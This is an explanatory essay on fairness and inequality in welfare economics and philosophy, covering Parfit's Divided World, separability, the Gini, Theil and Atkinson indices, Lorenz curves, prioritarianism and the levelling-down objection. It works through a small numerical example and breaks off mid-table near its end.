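# Distribution-level values: fairness, inequality, and identified versus statistical lives

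## What does it mean for a value to belong to a distribution?

A distribution-level value depends on how a good or burden is distributed across a population, so it can't be determined from any one member's situation alone. Equality of well-being is the standard example, because a person can be equal or unequal only in relation to others. Philosophers study such values in axiology, the theory of what makes one state of affairs better than another, and economists study them in welfare economics, the study of how good policies and states of society are. Disputes about the fair treatment of groups, and about whether a risk should fall on one person or on many, raise similar questions.

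In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit describes the Divided World, where half of humanity lives on each side of an ocean that nobody has crossed and neither half knows that the other exists. In one version, half the people are at level 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 145. The numbers stand for how well people's lives go, and Parfit stipulates that each extra unit benefits a person by roughly the same amount, however well off they already are. The unequal version has the higher average, 150 against 145, but someone may still think it worse.

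Suppose that a life at 100 is a decent one, so that there is nothing to object to in any individual life. The two halves never meet, so the objection cannot be to the usual effects of inequality either, such as envy or the power of the rich over the poor. An egalitarian has to answer that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others, which is an objection to the distribution.

### Six people and some terms

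In a small example, six people, A to F, have well-being levels of 10, 20, 30, 30, 40 and 50. This list of levels, one for each person, is a *distribution*. Its total is 180 and its average is 30.

The *population* is the set of individuals over whom someone assesses a distribution, here A to F. Choosing it is a substantive step. Parfit thinks that for people who believe inequality is bad in itself, the natural choice is everyone who ever lives. On that choice, it is bad if Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are now. *Membership* is who is in the population in a given outcome. If a seventh person, G, would be born under one policy but not another, the two outcomes differ in membership.

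A *unit* is what counts as one entry. Suppose the six levels are incomes, and that A lives with F, B with E, and C with D, each pair pooling its money. Individual incomes range from 10 to 50, but all three households have 30 a head, so the inequality disappears when the household is the unit. Economists often cannot choose the unit, because technical and legal obstacles usually keep them from individual records. They work instead with households or tax units and adjust the figures for differences in size and composition (Moyes 2009, *Mesurer les inégalités économiques*).

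Time raises the same difficulty. In *Inequality*, the philosopher Larry Temkin (2001) imagines two equally deserving servants of God. One enjoys every blessing for forty years while the other lives in misery, and then they change places for another forty. The two are equal if we compare whole lives, but grossly unequal throughout if we compare stages of life. Temkin thinks an egalitarian should object to this arrangement, though he keeps whole lives as one of several units worth comparing.

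A *partition* is a division of the population into groups. If A, B and C are in one group and D, E and F are in the other, the group averages are 20 and 40. Regrouping them with A, D and F in one group and B, C and E in the other makes both averages 30 without changing anyone's level.

The two remaining terms name conditions on how a value ranks distributions. *Anonymity* is the condition that a distribution's value stays the same when people swap levels. Moyes, who calls it symmetry, gives the example of the incomes (2, 7, 9, 3) and (7, 3, 2, 9), which are equally unequal because they are the same four numbers in a different order. Anonymity suits a concern with inequality between persons but is a poor fit for a concern about groups. If A and F trade levels under the first partition above, the group averages move from 20 and 40 to about 33 and 27, even though only the order of the levels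 has changed.

*Separability* is the condition that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to how its outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives an example with four people. Suppose that, when the third and fourth each have a well-being level of 5, it is better for the first two to be at 5 each than at 10 and 3. Separability implies that this is still better when the third is at 80 and the fourth at 30, because the choice affects only the first two people.

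### The strict test

Nobody can read a total off a single member either, since none of the six has a level of 180. Yet a total only accumulates facts about individuals one at a time, and it would be odd to put it in the same class as equality. A stricter test keeps them apart. A value is distribution-level in the strict sense if no sum of terms, each concerning one person, reproduces its ranking of distributions. Write w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the levels of n people. The value fails the test if there are functions f₁, f₂, …, fₙ such that ranking distributions by

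f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂) + … + fₙ(wₙ)

always gives the same order as the value itself. If there are no such functions, it passes.

Total well-being fails the test because each function can simply return the person's own level. The six people's levels add up to 180. Six people at 30 each would have the same total, so a ranking by total makes the two distributions equally good.

Inequality belongs to a distribution because no sum of one-person terms can track it, however it is measured. Raising F from 30 to 40 creates inequality if A to E are all at 30, but eliminates it if they are all at 40. Any such sum would change by the same amount, f(40) − f(30), in both cases, so it cannot go up in one and down in the other, as inequality does. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) observe more generally, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, that whether a gain to one person adds to equality depends on the welfare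 of the others.

The test is closely related to separability. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, calls a subset of the population separable if the ranking of distributions that differ only within that subset is the same whatever levels everyone else has. A ranking is strongly separable if every subset is separable. Broome relies on a 1954 theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu. If a continuous numerical function represents a ranking, the ranking is strongly separable exactly when a sum with one term per person can represent it. One case is therefore enough to show that a value is distribution-level, provided that changing the level of someone who fares the same in two distributions reverses how those distributions are ranked.

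One of Broome's formulas gives such a case. It scores a distribution by multiplying people's levels in pairs and adding the products. Suppose there are three people, A and B can be at either (1, 9) or (4, 4), and the choice doesn't affect C's level. If C is at 1, the unequal split scores 19 and the equal split scores 24. If C is at 10, the unequal split scores 109 and the equal split scores 96, so the ranking reverses.

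A ranking passes the strict test only if no additive formula produces it, however the ranking happens to be written. Consider a ranking by the sum of the square roots of people's levels of well-being. Broome points out that anyone can rewrite this score as total well-being minus a measure of the badness of inequality, where that measure is defined as the total minus the sum of square roots. In that form the ranking seems to include a concern for the pattern, but it still fails the strict test because the original sum of square roots is additive and gives the same ranking.

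The *leximin* ranking compares two distributions by their worst-off members, then by their second worst-off if those tie, and so on. It ranks raising A from 10 to 11 above any gain to the other five, however large. No numerical function represents this ranking, so no ordinary sum does, and leximin passes a literal reading of the test. But leximin is separable, because its ranking of two distributions never depends on people who are equally well off in both. Tarsney and Thomas note that it becomes additive if each person's contribution can be a list of numbers instead of a single number. Separability is therefore a better guide than the literal test when the two give different answers, and leximin is not a strictly distribution-level value.

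Temkin would resist the framing for a different reason. He rejects the common view of inequality as "simple, holistic, and essentially distributive" and calls it individualistic and comparative. On his account, inequality consists of the complaints of particular people who are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. One could measure A's complaint by adding the gaps between A and everyone better off, which gives 120. B's is then 70, C's and D's are 30 each, E's is 10, and F has none. These complaints form a sum with one term per person, but each term depends on other people's levels as well as that person's own. A's complaint would fall to zero if the others dropped to 10. The test excludes only sums whose terms each depend on one person's own level, so inequality passes on Temkin's account too. His objection does correct a careless way of talking about inequality as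 if it existed apart from the people it affects.

The result can also depend on whether the same people exist in every outcome. If the same six people always exist, average well-being is the total divided by six, so it ranks outcomes as the total does and fails the test. It passes once membership varies. Adding G at level 25 lowers the average from 30 to about 29.3, but would have raised it if the six had averaged 20. Tarsney and Thomas give a starker example, in which ten billion people are at level 1 and we can either raise them all to 2 or create some number of new people at 1.5. Creating enough new people gives the higher total, but raising the existing people always gives the higher average, because the average with the new people never reaches 1.5.

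A value that passes the test may still behave much like a sum in practice. Suppose that billions of people, at an average level of 30, will exist whatever anyone chooses. Adding one more person at level w then shifts the overall average by a tiny amount roughly proportional to w − 30, which depends only on that person's level and a fixed benchmark. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, when the unaffected population is large enough, rankings by average agree with a sum of this kind, and several egalitarian rankings agree with prioritarian sums.

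### Four candidate values

Inequality is the clearest example of a value that belongs to a distribution. Egalitarians believe it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. This view doesn't specify how to measure the badness, and economists' inequality indices sometimes rank the same distributions differently.

Whether priority for the worse off belongs in this group is disputed. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Equality versus Priority*, defines prioritarianism as the view that each person's welfare has diminishing marginal moral value, which depends only on that person's own level. This view offers a rival account of the Divided World. Moving everyone to 145 gives 45 units to each person at 100 and takes 55 from each person at 200, but the smaller gain may matter more because it goes to people whose lives are worse. This reasoning doesn't compare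 one person with another. The sum of square roots is a prioritarian ranking, and it fails the strict test. But it also favours more equal distributions of the same total, which is why Broome denies that only egalitarians give value to equality.

Group fairness requires some statistic of decisions or predictions, such as the share of loan applicants approved, to be equal across groups. Assessing it requires knowing who belongs to which group as well as each person's level, and it can conflict with equality between persons. Suppose the statistic is the group average, with A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other. If C and D both start at 30 and 5 units are transferred from D to C, the gap between the averages narrows from 20 to about 16.7, but C is now at 35 and D at 25. Temkin, who holds that individuals and not groups are the proper objects of moral concern, would count that transfer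 as a loss.

The last candidate is the difference between identified and statistical lives. An identified life is a particular known person at high risk, such as a trapped miner who will almost certainly die without a rescue. A statistical life is an expected death among many people who are each at small risk. For example, a hazard that gives each of a thousand people a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying also has an expected toll of one. Many people feel that the miner has a stronger claim to resources. That feeling may be about how the risk is distributed across people or about what the rescuers know, and only the first would make it a distribution-level value. Unlike the other examples, this one also requires choosing whether to judge a distribution by people's chances beforehand (ex ante) or by the results (ex post).

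### Why the agent's picture of the world matters

An agent that acts on any of these values, whether a person, a government department or a machine, needs a *world model*, which is an internal representation of what exists, what state it is in and how it changes. For total well-being, the model needs little detail. The agent could visit the six people in turn and add each person's level of well-being to a running sum, without keeping a record of the person. It could even represent the three households instead of the six people, as long as it knew each household's total.

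Inequality, unlike the total, depends on which units an agent's model includes. An agent whose model contains only three households at 30 a head will find nothing to correct, however much it cares about inequality between persons, because the model omits A's 10 and F's 50. If the model lists persons but not their groups, the agent cannot detect the gap between group averages of 20 and 40. Two agents can therefore hold the same value and agree on the total, yet disagree about whether anything is wrong.

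The inhabitants of the Divided World are in this position. Each person has heard only of people at their own level, whether 200 or 100. If people in either half assumed that the people they know of were the whole population, they would report perfect equality.

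## How is inequality measured?

An inequality index is a function that turns a list of levels into a single number, so that people can compare two distributions or follow one over time. Economists developed the standard indices for income, so we first treat the six levels from 10 to 50 as incomes and then return to well-being. Most economists start from axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable index should meet. One axiom is anonymity, and another is that the index should be zero when everyone has the same income.

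### The axioms

The main requirement for an inequality index is the Pigou-Dalton principle. Measured inequality must fall whenever a richer person gives money to a poorer one and the gap between them narrows. If F gives 5 to A, the six incomes become 15, 20, 30, 30, 40 and 45, and the index must fall.

Some common measures fail this principle. In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Schwartz and Winship imagine nine people with $1 each and a tenth with $1 million. If the tenth gives half the money to one of the others, the standard deviation of the logarithm of income rises from 1.80 to 2.28, so by this measure the gift increases inequality. The principle also has critics outside economics, and Moyes notes that it fell far short of unanimous support in questionnaire studies.

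The *population principle* is that copying the whole population leaves inequality unchanged. Twelve people, two at each of the six incomes, are as unequal as the original six. This allows comparisons between populations of different sizes. A population of three can be compared with a population of four by taking four copies of the first and three copies of the second, so that each has twelve people.

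The remaining axiom concerns changes in total income and has two rival versions. *Scale invariance* holds that multiplying every income by the same positive factor leaves inequality unchanged, so (20, 40, 60, 60, 80, 100) is as unequal as the original distribution. *Translation invariance* holds that adding the same amount to every income leaves inequality unchanged. Under this version, (40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80) is as unequal as the original. No index that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle can satisfy both. Economists call an index relative if it is scale invariant and absolute if it is translation invariant.

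### The Lorenz curve

To draw a Lorenz curve, one lines people up from poorest to richest and plots the share of total income that the poorest fraction of the population holds. If w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ wₙ are the incomes and μ is their average, the height of the curve at the fraction k/n is

L(k/n) = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) / nμ

Among the six people, the poorest sixth holds 5.6% of the total, the poorest third 16.7%, the poorest half 33.3%, the poorest two-thirds 50%, and the poorest five-sixths 72.2%. If incomes were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The curve falls further below that line as inequality grows.

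One distribution *Lorenz-dominates* another if its Lorenz curve is never lower and is higher at some point. Schwartz and Winship explain that accepting the Pigou-Dalton principle, the population principle and scale invariance amounts to accepting this comparison as a test of inequality. When one distribution dominates another, every relative index that satisfies these axioms ranks the two in the same order.

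Cowell (2006), in *Inequality: Measurement*, reports that the average income of the poorest fifth of US households grew by 10.1% between 1974 and 2004, while that of the richest fifth grew by 58.6%. The 1974 Lorenz curve lies above the 2004 curve throughout, so anyone who accepts the axioms must agree that relative inequality rose, whichever index they prefer.

### Four indices

The *Gini coefficient* averages the gaps between all pairs of people and divides by twice the average income:

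G = (1 / 2n²μ) Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ|

The gaps between the six people add up to 260. The double sum counts each gap twice, so G = 520 / (2 × 36 × 30), or about 0.241. On one version of Temkin's account, each person's complaint is the sum of their gaps to everyone better off, and the six complaints also total 260. The Gini is that total, scaled for the size and average income of the population. On a graph, it is the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve as a share of the area under the diagonal.

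The *Theil index* and the *mean log deviation* use the ratio of each income to the average:

T = (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ/μ) ln(wᵢ/μ)

MLD = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(μ/wᵢ)

They come to 0.100 and 0.118 for the six people. The mean log deviation weights people equally, whereas the Theil index weights them by their income. Both belong to the family of indices that can be written as the sum of inequality within groups and inequality between them.

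The *Atkinson index*, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, starts from a judgement about how good a distribution is. Suppose that its goodness is a sum of terms f(wᵢ), one for each person, where f rises with income but ever more slowly. The *equally distributed equivalent*, written ξ, is the level which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, so f(ξ) equals the average of the f(wᵢ). The index is the proportional gap between this level and the average income:

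A = 1 − ξ/μ

Scale invariance leaves little choice about f. As Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, shows for two people with incomes x and y, the rate at which society trades gains to one against losses to the other must stay the same when both incomes are multiplied by any t. This means that f′(x)/f′(y) = f′(tx)/f′(ty). Differentiating with respect to t and then setting t = 1 shows that xf″(x)/f′(x) is the same number at every income. Only powers of income and the logarithm have this property, apart from changes of unit and starting point. The result is

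ξ = [(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

The number ε, which must be above zero, is the degree of *inequality aversion*. When ε = 1 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it. For the six people that mean is about 26.7, so the index is 1 − 26.7/30, or about 0.111.

### When Lorenz curves cross

The indices can disagree about which of two groups is more unequal when the groups' Lorenz curves cross. Suppose two groups of three people each have a total of 100. In the first group, one person has 10 and the others have 45 each. In the second, one person has 60 and the others have 20 each. The poorest third holds 10% of the total in the first group and 20% in the second, but the poorest two-thirds hold 55% in the first and 40% in the second, so the curves cross.

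| Index | Six people | One poor person (10, 45, 45) | One rich person (20, 20, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.241 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| Theil | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| Mean log deviation | 0.118 | 0.201 | 0.145 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.111 | 0.182 | 0.135 |

The Gini ranks the group with one rich person as more unequal, because its gaps add up to 80, compared with 70 in the other group. The mean log deviation ranks the group with one poor person as more unequal, because the logarithm magnifies the shortfall of the person at 10. The Theil index ranks the two groups as almost equally unequal.

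Small transfers show where each index is most sensitive. Suppose one unit moves either from B, at 20, to A, at 10, or from F, at 50, to E, at 40. The Gini falls by the same amount in both cases because its response to a small transfer depends only on how many places apart the two people rank. In real income distributions, most people are bunched around the middle, so transfers there tend to change the Gini most. The effect on the Theil index depends on the ratio of the two incomes, so a very small transfer from B to A lowers it about three times as much as one from F to E. The difference is tenfold for the mean log deviation and about thirty-threefold for an Atkinson index with ε = 2. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) also falls equally in both cases, but its response depends on the gap between the two incomes rather than on rank.

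Lorenz curves often cross. Schwartz and Winship compared the income distributions of twelve countries around 1950 and found that the curves crossed in 50 of the 66 pairs. In one of these pairs, India and the United States, the poorest fifth of the population had 7.8% of all income in India and 4.8% in the United States, while the richest twentieth had 33.5% in India and 20.4% in the United States. The Atkinson index ranks India as more unequal when ε is below about 1.75, and the United States as more unequal when it is higher. Atkinson proved in 1970 that whenever two curves cross, two indices can satisfy all the axioms and still rank the distributions in opposite order.

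A stronger axiom, the *principle of diminishing transfers*, can settle some of these cases. It gives more weight to a transfer across a given income gap the lower the incomes involved. *More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson 2008), written in 1973, explores the comparisons that remain possible with third-order stochastic dominance, a mathematical test closely related to that principle. Adopting the principle rules out the Gini, the most familiar index, because the Gini does not satisfy it.

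### Why the choice of index is a moral one

In 1920 the economist Hugh Dalton proposed measuring inequality by the welfare a society loses because of it. Atkinson's 1970 paper developed this idea into the index above. According to Aaberge and colleagues (2017), the paper radically changed how economists think about inequality, though the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969.

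The equally distributed equivalent makes the judgement behind an index easy to see. Someone who chooses ε = 1 thinks that six people with 26.7 each would be as well off, as a group, as the actual six, and so would accept losing 11% of total income in exchange for equality. At ε = 0.5 the equivalent level is 28.4 and the acceptable loss is about 5%. At ε = 2 they are 22.9 and about 24%. As ε grows without limit, the equivalent level approaches A's 10, because only the poorest person counts in the limit. The incomes are the same in every case, so we cannot use them to choose ε.

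Atkinson suggested a thought experiment for choosing a value of ε. Suppose someone gives a dollar to a person with half their income, but some of the money is lost on the way. The transfer is worthwhile if at least 2^(−ε) dollars arrive, which is about 71 cents if ε = 0.5, 50 cents if ε = 1 and 25 cents if ε = 2.

Some researchers have tried to estimate ε instead. Schwartz and Winship report that surveys of how people's sense of well-being rises with income suggested values between 0.5 and 0.75, while estimates from consumer behaviour ranged from 0 to 10 and clustered around 2. Even a precise estimate of this kind would only describe how income affects well-being, and we would still have to decide how much to mind inequality in well-being itself.

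The Gini contains the same sort of judgement, though less visibly. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, interprets it, like the Atkinson index, as the percentage of welfare lost to inequality. On this interpretation, the equivalent level for the six people is 30 × (1 − 0.241), or about 22.8. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that the welfare function behind the Gini weights incomes by rank, most heavily for the poorest. For six people the weights are 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, so a unit of income for A counts eleven times as much as one for F.

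The welfare function behind the Atkinson index fails the strict test of a distribution-level value because it is a sum of one-person terms. With ε = 0.5, it gives the same ranking as the sum of square roots that Broome discusses. The function behind the Gini passes because a person's weight depends on how many others are richer or poorer. With three people, the weights are 5, 3 and 1, from poorest to richest. Suppose A and B can have incomes of either (1, 10) or (4, 4), while C's income stays the same. If C is at 1, the weighted sums are 18 and 21, so the equal split is better. If C is at 20, they are 55 and 52, so the unequal split is better. The two indices themselves both pass, as every measure of inequality does.

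Schwartz and Winship partly agree that someone who only wants to describe the facts can avoid making a moral choice between indices. They cite the economist Simon Kuznets, who found that developed countries had lower Ginis than underdeveloped ones but about the same standard deviation of log income. He concluded that development was associated with less inequality at the top of the distribution and made little difference at the bottom. Used together like this, the indices describe different parts of a distribution. But someone who wants a single answer to whether one society is more unequal than another has to make the moral choice.

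### When every income doubles

If all six incomes double, the Gini stays at 0.241, but the gap between A and F grows from 40 to 80, and the standard deviation, an absolute measure, doubles from 12.9 to 25.8. In *Global Inequality*, Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp (2017) illustrate the case against the relative view with what the money buys. When the richest person can afford two yachts instead of one, and the poorest two chickens instead of one, many people would say that inequality has increased.

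The absolute view has awkward consequences of its own. In *Dividing a cake (or) Distributional values in the measurement of economic inequality*, Subramanian (2014) compares a pair of people with incomes of 1 million and 2 million to a pair with incomes of zero and 1 million. Translation invariance makes these pairs equally unequal, although only the second includes someone destitute. He also finds a problem with scale invariance at the extreme, where it makes (0, 1) and (0, 100) equally unequal even though the poorer person has gained nothing and the richer one has a hundred times as much.

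Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute measures "leftist". He proposed "centrist" measures, which rise when all incomes grow by the same proportion and fall when everyone gains the same amount. The Krtscha measure, the variance of incomes divided by their average, is one example. It is 5.6 for the six people, 11.1 if their incomes double and 2.8 if each gains 30.

Kolm's labels suit a growing economy, but their political associations reverse when incomes shrink. In 1931, British sailors at Invergordon protested against a pay cut of a shilling a day on grounds of relative inequality, because it took a larger proportion of their pay than of the officers'.

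Whether global inequality has fallen depends on whether it is measured in relative or absolute terms. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues estimated the distribution of income among all the world's people from 1975 to 2010. Relative inequality fell substantially, mainly because countries' average incomes moved proportionally closer together. Absolute inequality rose throughout, and the Krtscha measure also rose. When they recalculated the 2010 figures as if every country had Nordic levels of domestic inequality, absolute inequality was still far above its 1975 level. They point out that there is no basis in economic theory for preferring either view.

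### What the numbers must mean

Income has a natural zero, and a dollar is the same unit for everyone. Well-being may have neither feature. An inequality index is well defined only if its result stays the same under every change of scale that preserves the underlying facts.

Relative indices need a *ratio scale*, which has a fixed zero, so it makes sense to call one level twice another. On an *interval scale*, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. If well-being is measured on an interval scale, every level can be relabelled by adding 100. The three people at (10, 45, 45) are then at (110, 145, 145), and those at (20, 20, 60) are at (120, 120, 160). Nobody's life has changed, but the mean log deviations are now 0.0082 and 0.0095, which reverses the ranking. The Gini still ranks these two groups as before, because they have the same average, but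 its values shrink to about 0.058 and 0.067. When averages differ, its ranking can also reverse.

Absolute measures such as the standard deviation need only an interval scale, because adding a constant to every level doesn't change the gaps between them. If the numbers only rank people from worse off to better off, even the Pigou-Dalton principle is meaningless, because we can't tell whether A gained as much as F lost. The mean log deviation is undefined if anyone's level is zero, and most relative indices would fail if any life were bad enough to count as negative.

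The Atkinson index needs a scale for income and a scale for the goodness that f assigns to it. Because Atkinson expresses the loss from inequality in income, the scale for individual welfare need only be an interval scale, whose zero point is arbitrary. This improves on Dalton's original measure, the proportion of total welfare lost through inequality, which changes with the zero point. Suppose that f is the square root. The six people's welfare then adds up to 31.98, against 32.86 if each had 30, so Dalton's loss is 2.7%. If f is the square root plus 10, the differences in welfare are the same, but Dalton's loss falls to about 0.9%. The equally distributed equivalent is 28.4 in both cases.

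All of these indices also require comparisons between people. If A's level of 10 were measured on A's own scale, it might correspond to 30 on F's scale, and the gap of 40 would be meaningless. Economists usually assume that the levels are comparable. Cowell describes the standard practice of dividing a household's income by its number of "equivalent adults", which adjusts for size and needs, and treating the result as a measure of each member's welfare. This assumes that people with equal adjusted incomes are equally well off, which is doubtful if one of them has an illness that the adjustment leaves out.

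In the Divided World, Parfit stipulates equal units of benefit. This lets us compare the gap of 100 between the two halves with other gaps, but it does not fix a zero, and the Gini coefficient depends on where zero is set. With levels of 100 and 200, the Gini is about 0.167, but if the same lives were labelled 0 and 100, it would be 0.5.

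## Is priority for the worse off a value of the distribution or of each person?

Someone who would rather have everyone in the Divided World at 145 may be an egalitarian, who objects to the inequality, or a prioritarian, who gives more weight to people whose lives are worse. The two positions usually recommend the same thing in practice, so it is hard to tell whether they are separate values or two descriptions of one.

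### The prioritarian formula

A prioritarian ranking gives each outcome the score

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where w₁ to wₙ are people's levels of well-being and g is a strictly increasing and strictly concave function. Because g is increasing, a gain to anyone raises the score. Because it is concave, a gain of a given size raises the score by less the better off the recipient already is. The square root, the logarithm and −1/w all have this shape for levels above zero, so prioritarianism is a family of rankings that differ in how strongly they favour the worse off. Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, uses w itself in place of g(w).

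A *generalized-Gini* ranking orders people from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's level by a fixed weight, which gets smaller at each step up the order. The welfare function behind the Gini coefficient is one example. The weight on a person's gain therefore depends on their place in the order, whereas in a prioritarian ranking it depends only on their own level. Leximin goes further and compares distributions only by the level of the worst-off person, unless there is a tie.

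The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these rankings on the Pigou-Dalton principle, separability and *continuity*. Continuity means that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after sufficiently small changes in people's levels.

| Ranking | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized-Gini | Yes | No | Yes |
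| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |

Utilitarianism fails the Pigou-Dalton principle because a transfer without loss leaves the total unchanged. Leximin fails continuity because it ranks (5, 100) above (5, 6) but ranks (4.99, 100) below (5, 6), and an even smaller drop would also reverse the ranking. In the encyclopedia's example, Darsh and a large group of other people all have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets tension headaches. A pill can either stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Leximin ranks helping Darsh higher, even if the group has thousands of members.

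Given anonymity and the *Pareto* conditions, prioritarian rankings are the only ones that satisfy all three conditions. The Pareto conditions say that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both, and that an outcome is better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. For populations of at least three, most of this result follows from Debreu's theorem. Separability and continuity allow the ranking to be represented by a score that adds up one term for each person. Anonymity then requires the same function for everyone, because swapping two people's levels must not change the ranking. The Pareto conditions make the function increasing. The Pigou-Dalton principle makes it strictly concave, because moving a unit from someone at 50 to someone at 10 must add more to the score at the lower level than it removes at the higher one.

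### How strong the priority must be

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a family with one healthy, happy child and another who has a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel says moving to the city would be an egalitarian decision, because it is more urgent to help the child who is worse off.

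In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) gives the healthy child a well-being level of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. He warns that such figures suggest a precision that comparisons of well-being don't have, but they still help show how much priority for the worse off it takes to justify choosing the city.

| Ranking | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better outcome |
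|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| Sum of square roots | 7.63 | 8.00 | Suburb |
| Sum of logarithms | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| Sum of −1/w | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City |
| Generalized-Gini, weights 3 and 1 | 50 | 52 | Suburb |
| Leximin | Worst off at 10 | Worst off at 9 | City |

The square root and the logarithm both give extra weight to the disabled child, but not enough to outweigh a gain to the other child that is five times as large. The function −1/w, which corresponds to an Atkinson index with ε = 2, ranks the city very slightly higher. Within the Atkinson family, the city ranks higher only if ε is above about 1.88. A generalized-Gini ranking puts the city first only if it gives the worse-off child more than five times the weight of the other. Anyone who thinks the family should clearly choose the city therefore needs a strong form of priority or some further reason.

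The Divided World requires less. Under the logarithm, having everyone at 145 is better. Under the square root, the unequal version is slightly better, because its equally distributed equivalent is about 145.7.

These thresholds also depend on where zero is on the well-being scale. If every level in Nagel's case were 8 lower, the city would be (12, 2) and the suburb (17, 1). Adding the logarithms of the levels ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the levels, so the logarithm would now favour the city, with a product of 24 against 17, although nothing about the children had changed. A prioritarian who uses one of these functions therefore needs a ratio scale for well-being, as does anyone who uses a relative inequality index.

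Parfit doubts that Nagel's reasoning is about equality. He asks whether it would be just as urgent to help the disabled child if there were no better-off sibling, and suspects that Nagel would say yes. Parfit compares priority to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe only because of their altitude, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a prioritarian thinks a benefit to someone whose level of well-being is 10 matters more because 10 is low, whether or not anyone is at 20.

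### The levelling-down objection

If inequality is bad in itself, removing it by any means must be an improvement in at least one respect. If a natural disaster left the better-off people as badly off as everyone else, nobody would gain, but an egalitarian would have to accept that the outcome was in one way better. Parfit's harsher example is blinding everyone who can see, without helping anyone who is blind. He calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

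Egalitarians can reply that equality isn't all they care about, so they would never recommend blinding anyone. Parfit calls them moderates if they think the loss of well-being always outweighs the gain in equality when nobody benefits. Moderates may still give equality considerable weight. They prefer an outcome with half the people at 100 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 100, but they can consistently think that half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than everyone at 100, even though the average is higher, at 135. The objection still applies to them, because they accept that levelling down is good in one respect.

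Prioritarians avoid the Levelling Down Objection because lowering anyone's level always lowers the score, and their ranking isn't based on any concern for equality that could count in favour of doing so. One can also avoid it by holding that inequality is unjust only when someone has acted wrongly in producing or maintaining it. But someone who takes this view can't object to the inequality in the Divided World, since nobody produced it deliberately. Parfit thinks the Levelling Down Objection has great force but is not decisive.

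In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that levelling down is good in one respect. He challenges the Slogan, his name for an assumption that he believes gives the objection much of its force. The Slogan holds that one situation cannot be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for someone.

Temkin offers two counterexamples. In one, a generation can have children immediately and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Waiting would produce different children, who would have better lives. If the generation doesn't wait, its children can't complain that waiting would have made them better off, because they would not have existed, and the parents gain. Having children immediately is worse for nobody, but most people think it is the worse policy.

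The other counterexample compares two afterlives. In one, saints fare better than sinners, as they deserve. In the other, nobody is worse off than in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. Many people would say the second is worse in some respect, even though it is worse for no one. A defender of the Slogan could treat desert as an exception, but would then need to explain why equality isn't another one. The defender could instead say that injustice is always bad for someone, but an egalitarian could say the same about inequality.

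The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies from the philosopher Nils Holtug. The first is that the objection doesn't need the Slogan. If four people could be at (3, 7, 10, 15), it seems wrong to say that (1, 1, 5, 5) is better in any respect, because the worst off are so much worse off. This example works only if we measure inequality in absolute terms. The Gini coefficient is about 0.33 for (1, 1, 5, 5) and 0.28 for (3, 7, 10, 15), so an egalitarian who uses it would agree that the levelled-down outcome is no better. Holtug's point would hold under either kind of measure if the levelled-down outcome put everyone at 1 instead.

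His other reply replaces the Slogan with a broader principle, under which coming into existence can be good for a person. Waiting would then be better for the children who exist because of it, while levelling down would still be better for nobody. This answers Temkin's case about the two generations but not the one about saints and sinners, where the same people exist in both afterlives.

Temkin also draws on the philosopher Ingmar Persson's argument that prioritarianism is itself an impersonal view. In a Pigou-Dalton transfer, one person gains exactly as much well-being as another loses, so the extra value a prioritarian finds in the result is not an extra benefit to anyone. If Persson is right, a strict concern with what is good for people counts against priority as well as equality. The objection therefore gives egalitarians a reason to become prioritarians only if prioritarians can explain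 why this kind of impersonal value is acceptable and the value of equality is not.

### Ancient Egypt and the asteroid

Moderate egalitarians and prioritarians agree that levelling down makes an outcome worse overall. To find a case where their rankings might differ, we have to look at people the choice doesn't affect.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit used the ancient Egyptians to argue against ranking outcomes by average well-being. If they had very good lives, having a child today is more likely to lower the average across everyone who ever lives. But Parfit thought research in Egyptology could not be relevant to whether we should have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same argument to a fixed population of three people, Able, Baker and Rick. A change would raise Able's well-being from 50 to 54 and lower Baker's from 100 to 90, without affecting Rick.

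| Situation | Able | Baker | Rick | Generalized-Gini, weights 3, 2 and 1 | Sum of square roots |
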